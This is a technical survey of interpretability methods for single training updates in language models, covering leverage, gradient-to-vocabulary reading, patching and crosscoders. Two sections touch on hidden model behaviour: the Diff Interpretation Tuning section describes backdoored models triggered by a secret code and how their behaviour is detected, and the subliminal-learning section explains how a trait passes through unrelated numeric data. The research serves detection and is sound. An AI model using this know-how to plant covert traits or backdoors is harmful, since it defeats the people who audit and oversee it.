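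### Leverage

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, published in October 2026, Shikhar Shiromani measures how much a model's outputs change per unit of weight change. The measure, called leverage, is the output change caused by a given weight change, divided by the average output change caused by random weight changes of the same size at the same state. A leverage of 1 means that training changed the outputs no more than a random weight change of that size would on average.

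The output change is the KL divergence between the predictions after and before the move. For a small displacement at one position in a text, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_{p}(J\Delta)$$

Here $J\Delta$ is the list of first-order logit changes, and the variance weights each token by its predicted probability $p$. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the displacement changes their logits by +0.02, −0.01 and 0. The variance is 0.000156, and the divergence is half that, 0.000078 nats. If random displacements of the same length cause 0.00000039 nats on average, the leverage is 200. Doubling the length quadruples both divergences, so leverage depends only on direction. Shiromani averages the divergence over about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code.

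The paper uses three random baselines, which differ in how much of the real displacement they keep:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What leverage above 1 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Only the total length | The direction matters more than a random one |
| Profile | The length within each weight matrix | The effect doesn't come only from which matrices moved |
| Sign-flip | The size of every weight's change, with random signs | The weights moved in a coordinated way |

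Leverage figures below use the isotropic baseline unless otherwise noted. Switching to the sign-flip baseline lowered leverage by less than half for most of the displacements from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the effect of those displacements therefore came from how the weights moved together, and looking only at the largest individual changes would miss this.

A simpler way to measure the output change is to move the weights slightly, run the model again and compare the outputs. But with 32-bit arithmetic, the measured divergence stops falling at about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a random relative displacement of $10^{-5}$ should cause a divergence of about $10^{-8}$ nats, so a reading of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ would make its leverage appear to be 3 when it is actually 1. In the worst case Shiromani found, this floor inflated the result 72-fold. Shiromani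 therefore computes $J\Delta$ exactly by automatic differentiation, without moving the weights, which takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model. Of the 659 simpler measurements well above the floor, 649 agreed with the exact values to within 4%.

### Leverage by training stage

The table gives the results for released models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Olmo 3 family, with some from Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

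| Training between the two checkpoints | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 |
| DPO | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |

Leverage measures how much a displacement changes the outputs for its length, not the total change. At the same state, a displacement with a leverage of 1 changes the outputs as much as one with a leverage of 10,000 if it is 100 times as long, as far as the approximation holds. Leverage also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

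The stages in the table moved the weights by very different distances, and leverage usually falls as training moves the weights farther from their starting point. In one supervised run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 267 to 35 as the relative displacement grew from 0.00024 to 0.0013. Shiromani found that at a displacement of about 0.001, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. In short reinforcement-learning runs on the same model, leverage didn't decline this way and stayed between about 200 and 320.

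Leverage also depends on the training recipe, even within DPO. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from the released starting checkpoint and got leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452 for the released model. A plain DPO recipe from the same checkpoint gave leverage five to six times lower. Most of the gap came from combining a length-normalized loss with a batch size of 128.

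Leverage against the sign-flip baseline, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$, also predicts how well a displacement survives compression. Suppose a researcher keeps each weight's change with probability $p$ and multiplies the kept changes by $1/p$. The expected damage, as a fraction of the displacement's own effect on the outputs, is

$$\frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}$$

For the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is 474. The predicted damage from keeping only 1% of the changes is 21%, and the measured damage was 22%. The formula is accurate to within about a factor of two as long as the predicted damage is below 50%. Supervised fine-tuning has a much lower $\rho_{\text{sign}}$, so its predicted damage reaches 50% when a far larger share of the changes is still kept.

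### Why long pretraining intervals look random

The change over the last 814 steps of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage had a leverage of 4 to 15 on ordinary prose and 750 on mathematics. Over intervals of 30,000 steps or more, leverage on prose fell to between 0.6 and 1.5. In Pythia-1.4B, leverage was 5.0 over the last 1,000 steps, 1.1 over the last 8,000 and 0.65 over the last 43,000.

Shiromani explains the decline with a simple model of training near a minimum of the loss. Each batch pushes the weights partly at random. In steep directions, the gradient soon pulls the weights back, so the pushes stop accumulating, but in flat directions they accumulate for much longer. Longer intervals therefore contain proportionally more movement in directions that barely affect the outputs, until the whole displacement affects them about as much as a random one would.

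The model still learned something. Pretraining moved the weights by a third of their length and improved the model, whereas a random displacement of that size would probably ruin it. Leverage can't distinguish the two because it describes small moves near the final state. The simple model also predicts a leverage of 1 on every kind of text, but leverage reached 25 on mathematics over the long intervals.

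### How precision affects leverage

Training in bf16 without a 32-bit copy of the weights erases small updates, which also changes the direction of the displacement. In Shiromani's runs, this left 36% to 99% of the weights unchanged and lowered leverage by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3 at equal displacement. Because only small weights could move, the changes also appeared to favour the weights that affect the outputs most, but this pattern mostly disappeared with 32-bit weights.

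Rounding a model only when saving it did much less harm. In the repeated OLMo 2 DPO runs, it hid changes in 48% of the weights but shifted leverage by only 3%. Discarding more of the small changes can matter, as in one Tülu 3 displacement where leverage halved when 93% of the weights appeared unchanged. Two bf16 checkpoints one reinforcement-learning update apart typically have identical values for about 99% of their weights, so their difference is a poor basis for measuring that update's leverage.

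### Applying leverage to one update

All these intervals span many updates, with the shortest being 25 to 50 steps in the controlled runs and 814 in pretraining. The definition, baselines and exact derivatives work equally well for a single update, but the numbers for each stage don't apply to one.

For a single step of pure gradient noise, Shiromani's simple model gives the ratio

$$\rho \to \frac{d \sum_k \lambda_k^2}{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}$$

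where $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in direction $k$ and $d$ is the number of directions. With 100 directions, one of curvature 100 and the rest of curvature 1, the ratio is about 25. So a single update could have high leverage without teaching the model anything, simply because noisy gradients concentrate in steep directions. The formula assumes plain gradient descent near a minimum, and the paper doesn't test it on a real single update.

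A random direction is therefore too weak a control for one batch. If an update has a leverage of 500 and updates from other batches at the same state have leverages between 450 and 550, the batch was ordinary. With Adam, measuring the history and current parts separately also helps, since most of the whole displacement's leverage may come from earlier batches.

### Reading a gradient as words

Leverage measures how much an update changes the outputs, without showing what it changes them to. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, translate gradients into the model's vocabulary. Their method relies on the way training computes the gradient of a weight matrix $W$. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $x_i$ be the matrix's input at token $i$ and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there, both written as rows. Then

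$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. If $x = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the table has rows (0.5, −1) and (1, −2). After a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the matrix's output for the same input changes by $-0.1\,\lVert x\rVert^2\delta = (-0.25, 0.5)$. For a new input $x'$, the change is $-0.1\,(x \cdot x')\,\delta$, so the update changes the output for inputs that resemble $x$. The input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to $x$, gives the same output as before.

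A feed-forward layer has two such matrices. The first matrix's $x_i$ and the second's $\delta_i$ are the same length as the final vectors that the model turns into token predictions. Katz and colleagues can therefore score every token by passing $x_i$ and $\delta_i$ through the model's output table, a technique called the logit lens. Because a gradient step subtracts $\delta_i$, the update promotes the tokens with the lowest $\delta_i$ scores.

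In a mechanism called "imprint and shift", the update adds copies of the current input to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly each neuron will respond to similar inputs. In the second matrix, the update shifts the layer's output towards the new answer.

In one demonstration, GPT-2 medium completed "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", and the researchers made a single update towards "Paris". Each of its feed-forward matrices holds about 4.2 million weights, but the prompt has six tokens, so six pairs of vectors describe the whole gradient. These are the results for the second matrix in layer 14:

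| Prompt token | Length of $\delta_i$ | Tokens the update promotes |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, ienne |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Copenhagen |

In the first matrix, the input at "for" reads as "Team", so the update ties something like the idea of a team to "Paris". But only part of the update is readable, because the vector at "Messi" is as long as the one at "for" and its tokens make no sense.

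To test the "shift" part of the explanation, Katz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL without using the gradient. They multiplied the last token's input by the output vector of the desired answer and added the result to one matrix. This produced the new answer in 99.4% of 1,000 edits, so inserting the answer's vector is enough to change the response. It worked on only 41.6% of paraphrases, compared with 71.9% for ROME, an established editing method, so the edit may have changed the response more than the model's knowledge.

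Real updates are harder to interpret. A Pythia batch contains about two million tokens, whose outer products are added together in the same matrix. Adam then rescales every weight separately, so the weight change is no longer a sum of the same vectors. A researcher can instead apply the method to the gradient of a single example, before the optimizer changes it. Even then, the method covers only the feed-forward layers and is least reliable in the early ones.

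### Reading gradients neuron by neuron

An early experiment recorded every example's gradient while training small three-layer language models on Wikipedia text with plain gradient descent. The researchers first compared whole batches with the weight changes they produced and found no discernible relationship. They then looked at individual examples. At each step they kept the 1,000 largest changes, about 0.13% of the model's weights, and searched for words unusually common in the texts that caused them. Many of these weights belonged to the same few neurons.

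Texts containing "war" often caused large changes in one neuron of the last layer. Disabling this neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after. In the examples shown, the model began to predict "war" once the neuron was off, so the neuron may have been suppressing the word. Its activity on "war" looked like that of neighbouring neurons, so the researchers would not have found it from activations alone.

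The neuron also affected "film", "song" and "road", so calling it a "war" neuron is too simple. Forty-six neurons had enough associated texts to examine, and only 23 of them, about 2% of all feed-forward neurons, showed a link to particular words. Almost all were in the last layer, and the method found nothing in the attention heads. The researchers settled on their rule for picking words after several others had given useless results, and they didn't test it on a fresh model.

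Storage is another obstacle. The gradients of one small model took up 882 GB, even without its embeddings. The researchers estimate that a model the size of GPT-3 would need about 490 exabytes.

Looking for outliers also misses changes spread over many neurons. If an update shifts each of 10,000 neurons by 0.01, none stands out, but together they move the activity a distance of 1 along one direction. A dictionary of feature directions, such as a crosscoder learns from activations, could make this shift visible. For the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, the researcher would take the dot product of $-\delta_i$ with each feature's direction and rank the results, instead of ranking tokens. This can reveal only features already in the dictionary, so it might miss one that the update is just beginning to build.

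### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an interpreter instead of designing one by hand. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each on a known topic.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter added, correctly answers the question "What topic were you trained on?"
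3. Add the adapter to a copy it has never seen and ask the same question.

In the main test by Goel and colleagues, each copy brought up its topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. The adapter didn't need the code. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, while the fine-tuned model scored 1.21 when asked directly. A second adapter scored 4.22 at recovering the headline behind a set of invented news stories.

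The adapters learned narrow skills. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, scores little better than those from asking the model directly. Adapters trained to report the secret code got 0 of 100 right for each of five models, so a backdoor's behavior may be much easier to discover than its trigger.

The tests covered only complete fine-tuning runs, each with one clear theme. A single pretraining update is far smaller and combines the effects of a thousand texts. To interpret one, a researcher would probably have to train an adapter on many labelled updates from the same starting state. The adapter would give a fluent answer even if the update contained nothing to report, so the researcher would also have to run it on control updates and the unchanged model for comparison.

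### How an update can carry a trait its text doesn't show

Reading the training batch instead of the weights can miss what a model learns from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the sequences contained no reference to owls. The preference generally did not transfer when the second model came from a different base model.

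They also prove a theorem about one update that explains why this can happen. A teacher and a student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small gradient step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$ on some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, for example one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. With squared error as the measure of imitation, the argument runs as follows:

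1. On an input $x$, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
2. A step with learning rate $\eta$ that reduces this gap moves the student by $\Delta_S \approx \eta\varepsilon J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta_T$.
3. The dot product of the two movements is therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

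Since $\Delta_T$ points against the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_T$, the student's step lowers the teacher's loss unless the dot product is zero. The dot product is zero when the teacher's step had no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs. A similar argument works for the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the output is the dot product of the input and two weights, and the teacher's weights change by (0.10, 0.05). On the input (1, 1), its output rises by 0.15. A student trained on that output with a learning rate of 0.1 changes its weights by (0.015, 0.015), which is partly in the teacher's direction. This happens whatever the input is about, as long as the output depends on some of the weights that the teacher changed. Removing every mention of owls from the text doesn't prevent it, because the teacher's changed weights also affect which numbers it is likely to write.

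The theorem covers one small step from identical weights, and it guarantees the direction of the change but not a noticeable effect. Sampled text gives a noisier signal than the teacher's full probabilities, so a preference takes many updates to become visible. To look for such a trait in one update, a researcher can compute two updates from the same pre-update state, one using the teacher's numbers and the other using numbers that the unmodified model wrote for the same prompts. If the teacher's weights are available, the cosine between the teacher's displacement and the difference between the two updates shows whether the student moved towards the teacher.

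## Finding which internal mechanisms changed

A researcher may know how an update changed a model's weights and outputs without knowing which parts of the model now work differently. To find out, researchers compare the two checkpoints' activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while it processes a text. They usually describe the results in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this noun is plural", that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, that together carry out one computation.

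It is easy to show that activations differ between checkpoints, but harder to identify the features or components behind the difference. Only an intervention can show that those features or components cause the changed behaviour.

### Activations on identical inputs

The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same text, with dropout switched off, and subtracts the activations at each layer and token. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later components take as input. A difference in the stream after layer 10 therefore includes the effects of every earlier change. Comparing the outputs of individual attention heads narrows the search, but a head's output can change just because its input did.

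A single update changes nearly every weight and therefore nearly every activation, so comparing internal mechanisms requires a control update, just as comparing losses does.

A large activation difference may not affect behaviour, because later layers can compensate for it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) tracked OLMo 1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement, such as whether it prefers "the keys are" to "the keys is". Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, but the middle layer's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

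The gradient helps to pick out components worth testing. If $a_c$ is the output of component $c$, its change affects the probe's loss by approximately

$$\nabla_{a_c}\mathcal{L} \cdot \big(a_c^{\text{post}} - a_c^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

If a head's output changed by (0.02, −0.01) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (1.5, 0.5), the estimated increase in loss is 0.025 nats. One backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every component. The estimates can't be summed across layers, because a change in a later head's output may only result from a change in an earlier head's.

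### Patching in both directions

Activation patching tests a component directly. For two states one update apart, the procedure is:

1. Run both states on the same probe and save their activations.
2. Copy a component's activation from the post-update state back into the same state. The output should stay exactly the same, and if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code.
3. Copy the component's pre-update activation into the post-update model and let the later layers run. If the old behaviour returns, the new behaviour depended on the change in that activation.
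4. Copy the post-update activation into the pre-update model. If the new behaviour appears, the change in that activation is enough to produce it.
5. Repeat both patches with activations from a control update, and on probes that played no part in choosing the component.

The results are easiest to read as fractions of the total change. Suppose an update lowers the loss on a town's founding date from 5.00 to 4.97 nats. If restoring one head's old output in the post-update model raises the loss to 4.99, that undoes two thirds of the improvement. If putting the head's new output into the pre-update model lowers the loss to 4.985, that reproduces half of the improvement. These fractions are unreliable if the total change is close to the numerical noise.

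Patching between models comes from research on fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) gave language models descriptions of objects in boxes and asked what a given box contained. The same circuit was mainly responsible for the answers in a Llama model and in versions of it fine-tuned on other data, including arithmetic. They copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original and traced the fine-tuned models' better performance to components of this circuit. Their models were a whole fine-tuning run apart, but the method works the same way for checkpoints one update apart.

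### Swapping groups of weights

The researcher can also exchange weights instead of activations. If $S$ is a set of weight groups, such as individual heads or layers, the mixed model is

$$\theta_S = \theta_t + \sum_{g \in S} \Delta_{t,g}$$

If $S$ contains one group, the model has only that group's part of the update. We can see what the update would have done without a group by including all the others in $S$. For a small update, adding one group changes the loss by about that group's share in loss change allocation, so these shares can help us choose which groups to test.

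An attention head's output can change after an update because its own weights changed or because its input from earlier layers changed. Patching in the head's old output undoes both effects, while swapping in its old weights undoes only the first. If the patch removes the new behaviour but the swap has little effect, the head is probably passing on a change that began earlier in the model.

Copying the entire residual stream at every token makes the two methods equivalent. For example, copying it after layer 10 from the pre-update model into the updated one gives the same output as a model with the old embeddings, the old weights through layer 10, and the new weights above it. Repeating this at each layer shows where the update changes the output. If the two methods' outputs at any layer differ by more than rounding error, that points to a mistake.

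### Changes that matter only together

The effects of single components may not add up to the effect of the whole update. In this example, an update changed two heads and lowered a probe's loss by 0.10 nats. The table compares the patching results expected if the improvement needed both changes with those expected if either was enough.

| Patch | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
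| New output of head A into the old model | No improvement | 0.10 improvement |
| New output of head B into the old model | No improvement | 0.10 improvement |
| Old output of head A into the new model | 0.10 lost | Nothing lost |
| Old output of head B into the new model | 0.10 lost | Nothing lost |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would find either two crucial heads or two irrelevant ones. Patching in both directions, and then patching the two heads together, shows how they interact. The size of the interaction is

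$$J = \mathcal{L}_{AB} - \mathcal{L}_A - \mathcal{L}_B + \mathcal{L}_0$$

where the subscripts show which changes are present. It is zero when the separate effects add up.

When a mechanism is mature, the changes that one update makes to its components usually interact little. Suppose a head finds the town's name with strength $a$ and a feed-forward layer turns it into a date with strength $b$, so that the model's success depends on $ab$. If an update raises both strengths from 1 to 1.1, each change alone adds 0.10 to $ab$ and together they add 0.21, so the interaction contributes only 0.01. But if both strengths rise from 0 to 0.1, each change alone adds nothing and together they add 0.01. Testing one component at a time is therefore least informative when a mechanism is beginning to form.

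Ruscio and colleagues measured $J$ for two parts of one update, the optimizer history and the current gradient. On held-out prompts, the history alone would have raised the old-task loss by 0.372 nats, and the current gradient alone would have lowered it by 0.009. Together they raised it by 0.290, about 0.07 less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Reversing forgetting with a rotation

That update is the one to OLMo-1B, in the experiment with numbered objects, for which the first-order estimate had the wrong sign. Ruscio and colleagues also used a variant of patching at layers 0, 1 and 9 on four OLMo updates from that experiment, all made while the model was learning the second set of assignments. They turned the new activations back towards their earlier orientation to test whether the old behaviour would return.

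To do this, they fitted a rotation to pairs of activations at the prompt's last token. Let each row of $X$ be a post-update activation and the same row of $Y$ the pre-update activation for the same prompt. The rotation $Q$ is the solution to

$$\min_{Q} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I,\ \det Q = 1$$

A rotation keeps all lengths and angles between activations the same, so it changes only their orientation relative to the later layers. The fit used 32 prompts about 16 of the objects, and the test used the other 16. Separate test objects were essential because the rotation had 2,016 free angles at layer 0 of the main example, where it acted in 64 dimensions.

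In that example, the loss on the old task rose from 0.086 to 0.376 nats across update 21, and accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Rotating the activations after layer 0 lowered the loss to 0.110, reversing 92% of the increase, and restored accuracy to 100%. Results improved on 13 of the 16 test objects and on the new task. The inverse rotation lowered the loss by only 0.009 nats. Four random rotations through the same angles changed the loss by −0.004 to +0.017 nats, and random shifts of the same length as the rotation's displacement always raised it.

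The results elsewhere were much less consistent. The table compares the rotation with a mean shift, which adds the same vector to every activation. Each entry is the change in old-task loss in nats, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Update | Layer 0: rotation | Layer 0: mean shift | Layer 1: rotation | Layer 1: mean shift | Layer 9: rotation | Layer 9: mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
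| Seed 1, update 20 | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.003 | +0.050 | +0.079 | −0.010 |
| Seed 1, update 21 | −0.266 | −0.047 | +0.019 | −0.200 | −0.014 | −0.042 |
| Seed 1, update 48 | −0.196 | −0.088 | −0.133 | −0.022 | −0.194 | −0.098 |
| Seed 3, update 7 | −0.015 | −0.013 | −0.029 | −0.040 | −0.336 | −0.345 |

The rotation lowered the loss in eight of 12 cases, but it raised accuracy only in the main example. The simpler mean shift did better in six cases, though in one by less than 0.001 nats. In Pythia, rotations at 12 sites in two runs had almost no effect, changing the old-task loss by between −0.0002 and +0.0027 nats. Only three of those changes were improvements.

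Even the main example is hard to interpret. The rotation restored the old behaviour, but on the test objects it left the activations slightly further from their pre-update values than they were without it, with a mean squared distance of 0.00624 compared with 0.00603. When Ruscio and colleagues applied the rotation to the pre-update model, it also raised the loss from 0.086 to 0.136. So the orientation of the activations strongly affected the answers in the updated model, but this doesn't show that the update caused forgetting by rotating them. Copying in the pre-update activations themselves would be a more direct test.

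### Crosscoders

Patching requires choosing a component, but a component may represent many features at once. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning a dictionary of thousands of feature directions and describing each activation as a sum of a few of them. However, feature 512 in a dictionary trained on one checkpoint does not correspond to feature 512 in a dictionary trained on another.

A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints. With $x^c$ for the activation at checkpoint $c$ on a given token, it computes

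$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x^c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ says how active each feature is on that token, and all checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^c_{\text{dec}}$, which gives every feature a direction and a length there. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity:

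$$\sum_c \lVert x^c - \hat x^c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty pushes the length of its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero. Researchers therefore treat this length as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. A feature with a length of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one has a relative decoder norm of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, so it belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

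Because the checkpoints share $f$, a single crosscoder feature can't represent a change in when that feature is active. If an update makes an existing "founding date" feature respond to a new town, the crosscoder has to add another feature for the new cases or leave the change in its error. Such changes are probably more common in a single update than entirely new features.

### Features across pretraining

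Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, using about 400 million tokens for each. They chose checkpoints where the activations or the accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

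To find the features that mattered for agreement, they estimated each one's indirect effect, which is how much removing it would shift the model from the correct verb form towards the wrong one. They then compared the size of this effect across checkpoints:

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}{|\text{IE}^{c_1}_i| + |\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}$$

When three checkpoints are compared, each one's score is its share of the total. One feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", scored 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion, so it was almost irrelevant to agreement at first.

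Many of Pythia's early features responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later ones responded to grammatical classes, including prepositions and nouns made from verbs. Some of the later features became important only after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, shared features replaced separate ones for individual languages, especially for languages written in Latin script.

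Bayazit and colleagues caution that the gradient method they used to estimate the effects doesn't guarantee causation, and that naming features involves judgement. The ratio also discards the effects' overall size and sign. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 score 0.75, and so do effects of 0.1 and 0.3. If a feature goes from helping by 0.1 to hurting by 0.1, it scores 0.5 and looks unchanged. Selecting the features with the largest effects reduces the problem with size but not the problem with sign.

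In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) covered more of the training run. For the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Some features were present from random initialization and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. In the smaller model, most features that emerged during training persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those involved in continuing repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation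 was only 0.31.

They followed up the feature analysis with ablations. On agreement and two other tasks, removing a few dozen of the most important features reliably disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. This is stronger evidence than decoder lengths alone that the model relies on these features at each checkpoint, but it doesn't show which updates created them. Even around step 1,000, the neighbouring public checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the data can't show whether a feature formed in one update or over several hundred.

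### Can a dictionary detect one update?

A dictionary's reconstruction error changes the loss much more than an ordinary update does. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced a model's activations with their crosscoders' reconstructions, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2 nats, and by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. The simulated EuroLLM updates that Eichin and colleagues studied changed the loss by about 0.0006 nats on average, which is more than 300 times smaller than 0.2.

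Much of the reconstruction error cancels if the researcher uses a frozen dictionary, which comes from the pre-update model and is applied unchanged to both states. Suppose an activation has a length of 10, its reconstruction error has a length of 3, and the update moves the activation by 0.01. The error is 300 times as large as the movement. But if the error itself moves by only 0.004, the dictionary accounts for 84% of the squared movement ($1 - 0.4^2$). This percentage is worth reporting with every result, because a low value means the update mostly changed something that the dictionary doesn't contain.

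Training a new crosscoder on the two adjacent states would probably fail. It could give both states identical decoders, halfway between the two, which would add only about 0.00005 to a squared error of 18, or three parts in a million. The training loss would therefore barely penalize the crosscoder for leaving out the update. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, so if the researcher trains a separate dictionary on each state, the two may differ even when the model doesn't. The researcher can measure this instability by training two dictionaries on the same state with different seeds.

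The ReLU in a frozen dictionary hides any change in a feature that stays below its activation threshold, so the researcher should also compare the values before the threshold is applied. The dictionary also can't contain a feature that the model hasn't learned yet. To track such a feature, the researcher can train a crosscoder on checkpoints thousands of updates apart, pick out a feature that appears between them, and measure activity along its direction after each update in between. This works only as long as the direction stays roughly the same.

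### Known artefacts

Crosscoders can report a feature as unique to one model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the sparsity penalty. Take a feature whose activity is fixed at 1 and whose true length in one model is $\alpha$. Choosing the decoder length $d$ that minimizes $(\alpha - d)^2 + \lambda d$ gives

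$$d = \max(0,\ \alpha - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty shrinks a true length of 2.0 to 1.8 and a true length of 0.15 to zero. The feature then looks unique to the first model, although the second has a weak version of it. The penalty can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model.

To check whether features were really unique to one model, Minder and colleagues estimated directly how much of each one was present in the other model's activations. They also got fewer false reports by limiting how many features could be active at once instead of penalizing the size of their activations. One small update is unlikely to create a complete feature, so a feature that appears in only one of two adjacent checkpoints should be treated as an artefact until such a check rules that out.

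Feature directions also drift. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and turned more slowly afterwards. If the cosine between a feature's old and new directions is 0.8, a measurement along the old direction picks up only 80% of the feature's activity, and the feature wrongly seems to have weakened. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each checkpoint its own decoder. With a frozen dictionary, the researcher can refit the feature's direction on the later checkpoint and compare the two. A probing classifier trained on one checkpoint may likewise lose accuracy on another because directions have turned, so it needs to be refitted there before the drop can be counted as a loss of information.

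*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. The average difference in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened this trace of the subject.

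A method that works well on such models may therefore have detected only a constant bias, and it could fail on a model trained on varied data. Ordinary pretraining batches are varied, but a batch of near-copies of one document could leave a similar bias. To check for this, the researcher can average the activation difference over unrelated texts, subtract that average, and see whether the remaining difference depends on the input. This simple explanation is worth testing first because the mean shift gave strong results in OLMo.

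### What each conclusion requires

To claim that a representation moved, it is enough to show that activations on identical inputs differ by more than numerical noise and by more than they do after control updates. It also helps to check whether the movement is a constant shift, a rotation or a change in the distances between activations. A constant shift leaves the model's distinctions between inputs intact, while a change in distances may mean that the model now separates inputs it used to treat alike. These comparisons do not show that the movement affects behaviour.

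To show that a component carries the changed behaviour, the researcher needs to patch it in both directions on new probes and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. Swapping the component's weights then shows whether the change began there or upstream. If the claim is about a named feature, the researcher also needs to test it on inputs that distinguish the proposed meaning from alternatives. For example, a supposed founding-date feature should respond to "established in" followed by a year but not to the year of a battle. Patching alone can't show this, because it would give the same result for a feature that responds to any year.

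The claim that a new mechanism formed is much stronger, because it requires that the old model lacked the mechanism, not that it had it but rarely used it. Researchers can test this by giving the old model's later layers the new model's activations. If the old model then produces the answer, the later part of the mechanism already existed and the update only supplied its input. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning had improved an existing circuit, but it could easily have looked like the source of a new ability.

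The researcher also has to show that the new components work together on cases outside the training batch, and that preventing their formation prevents the ability. To test the second claim, the researcher can fork the training run and use the same batches in both copies, but freeze those components at their earlier weights in one. If the model with frozen components still learns the ability through other components, the mechanism wasn't necessary for learning it.

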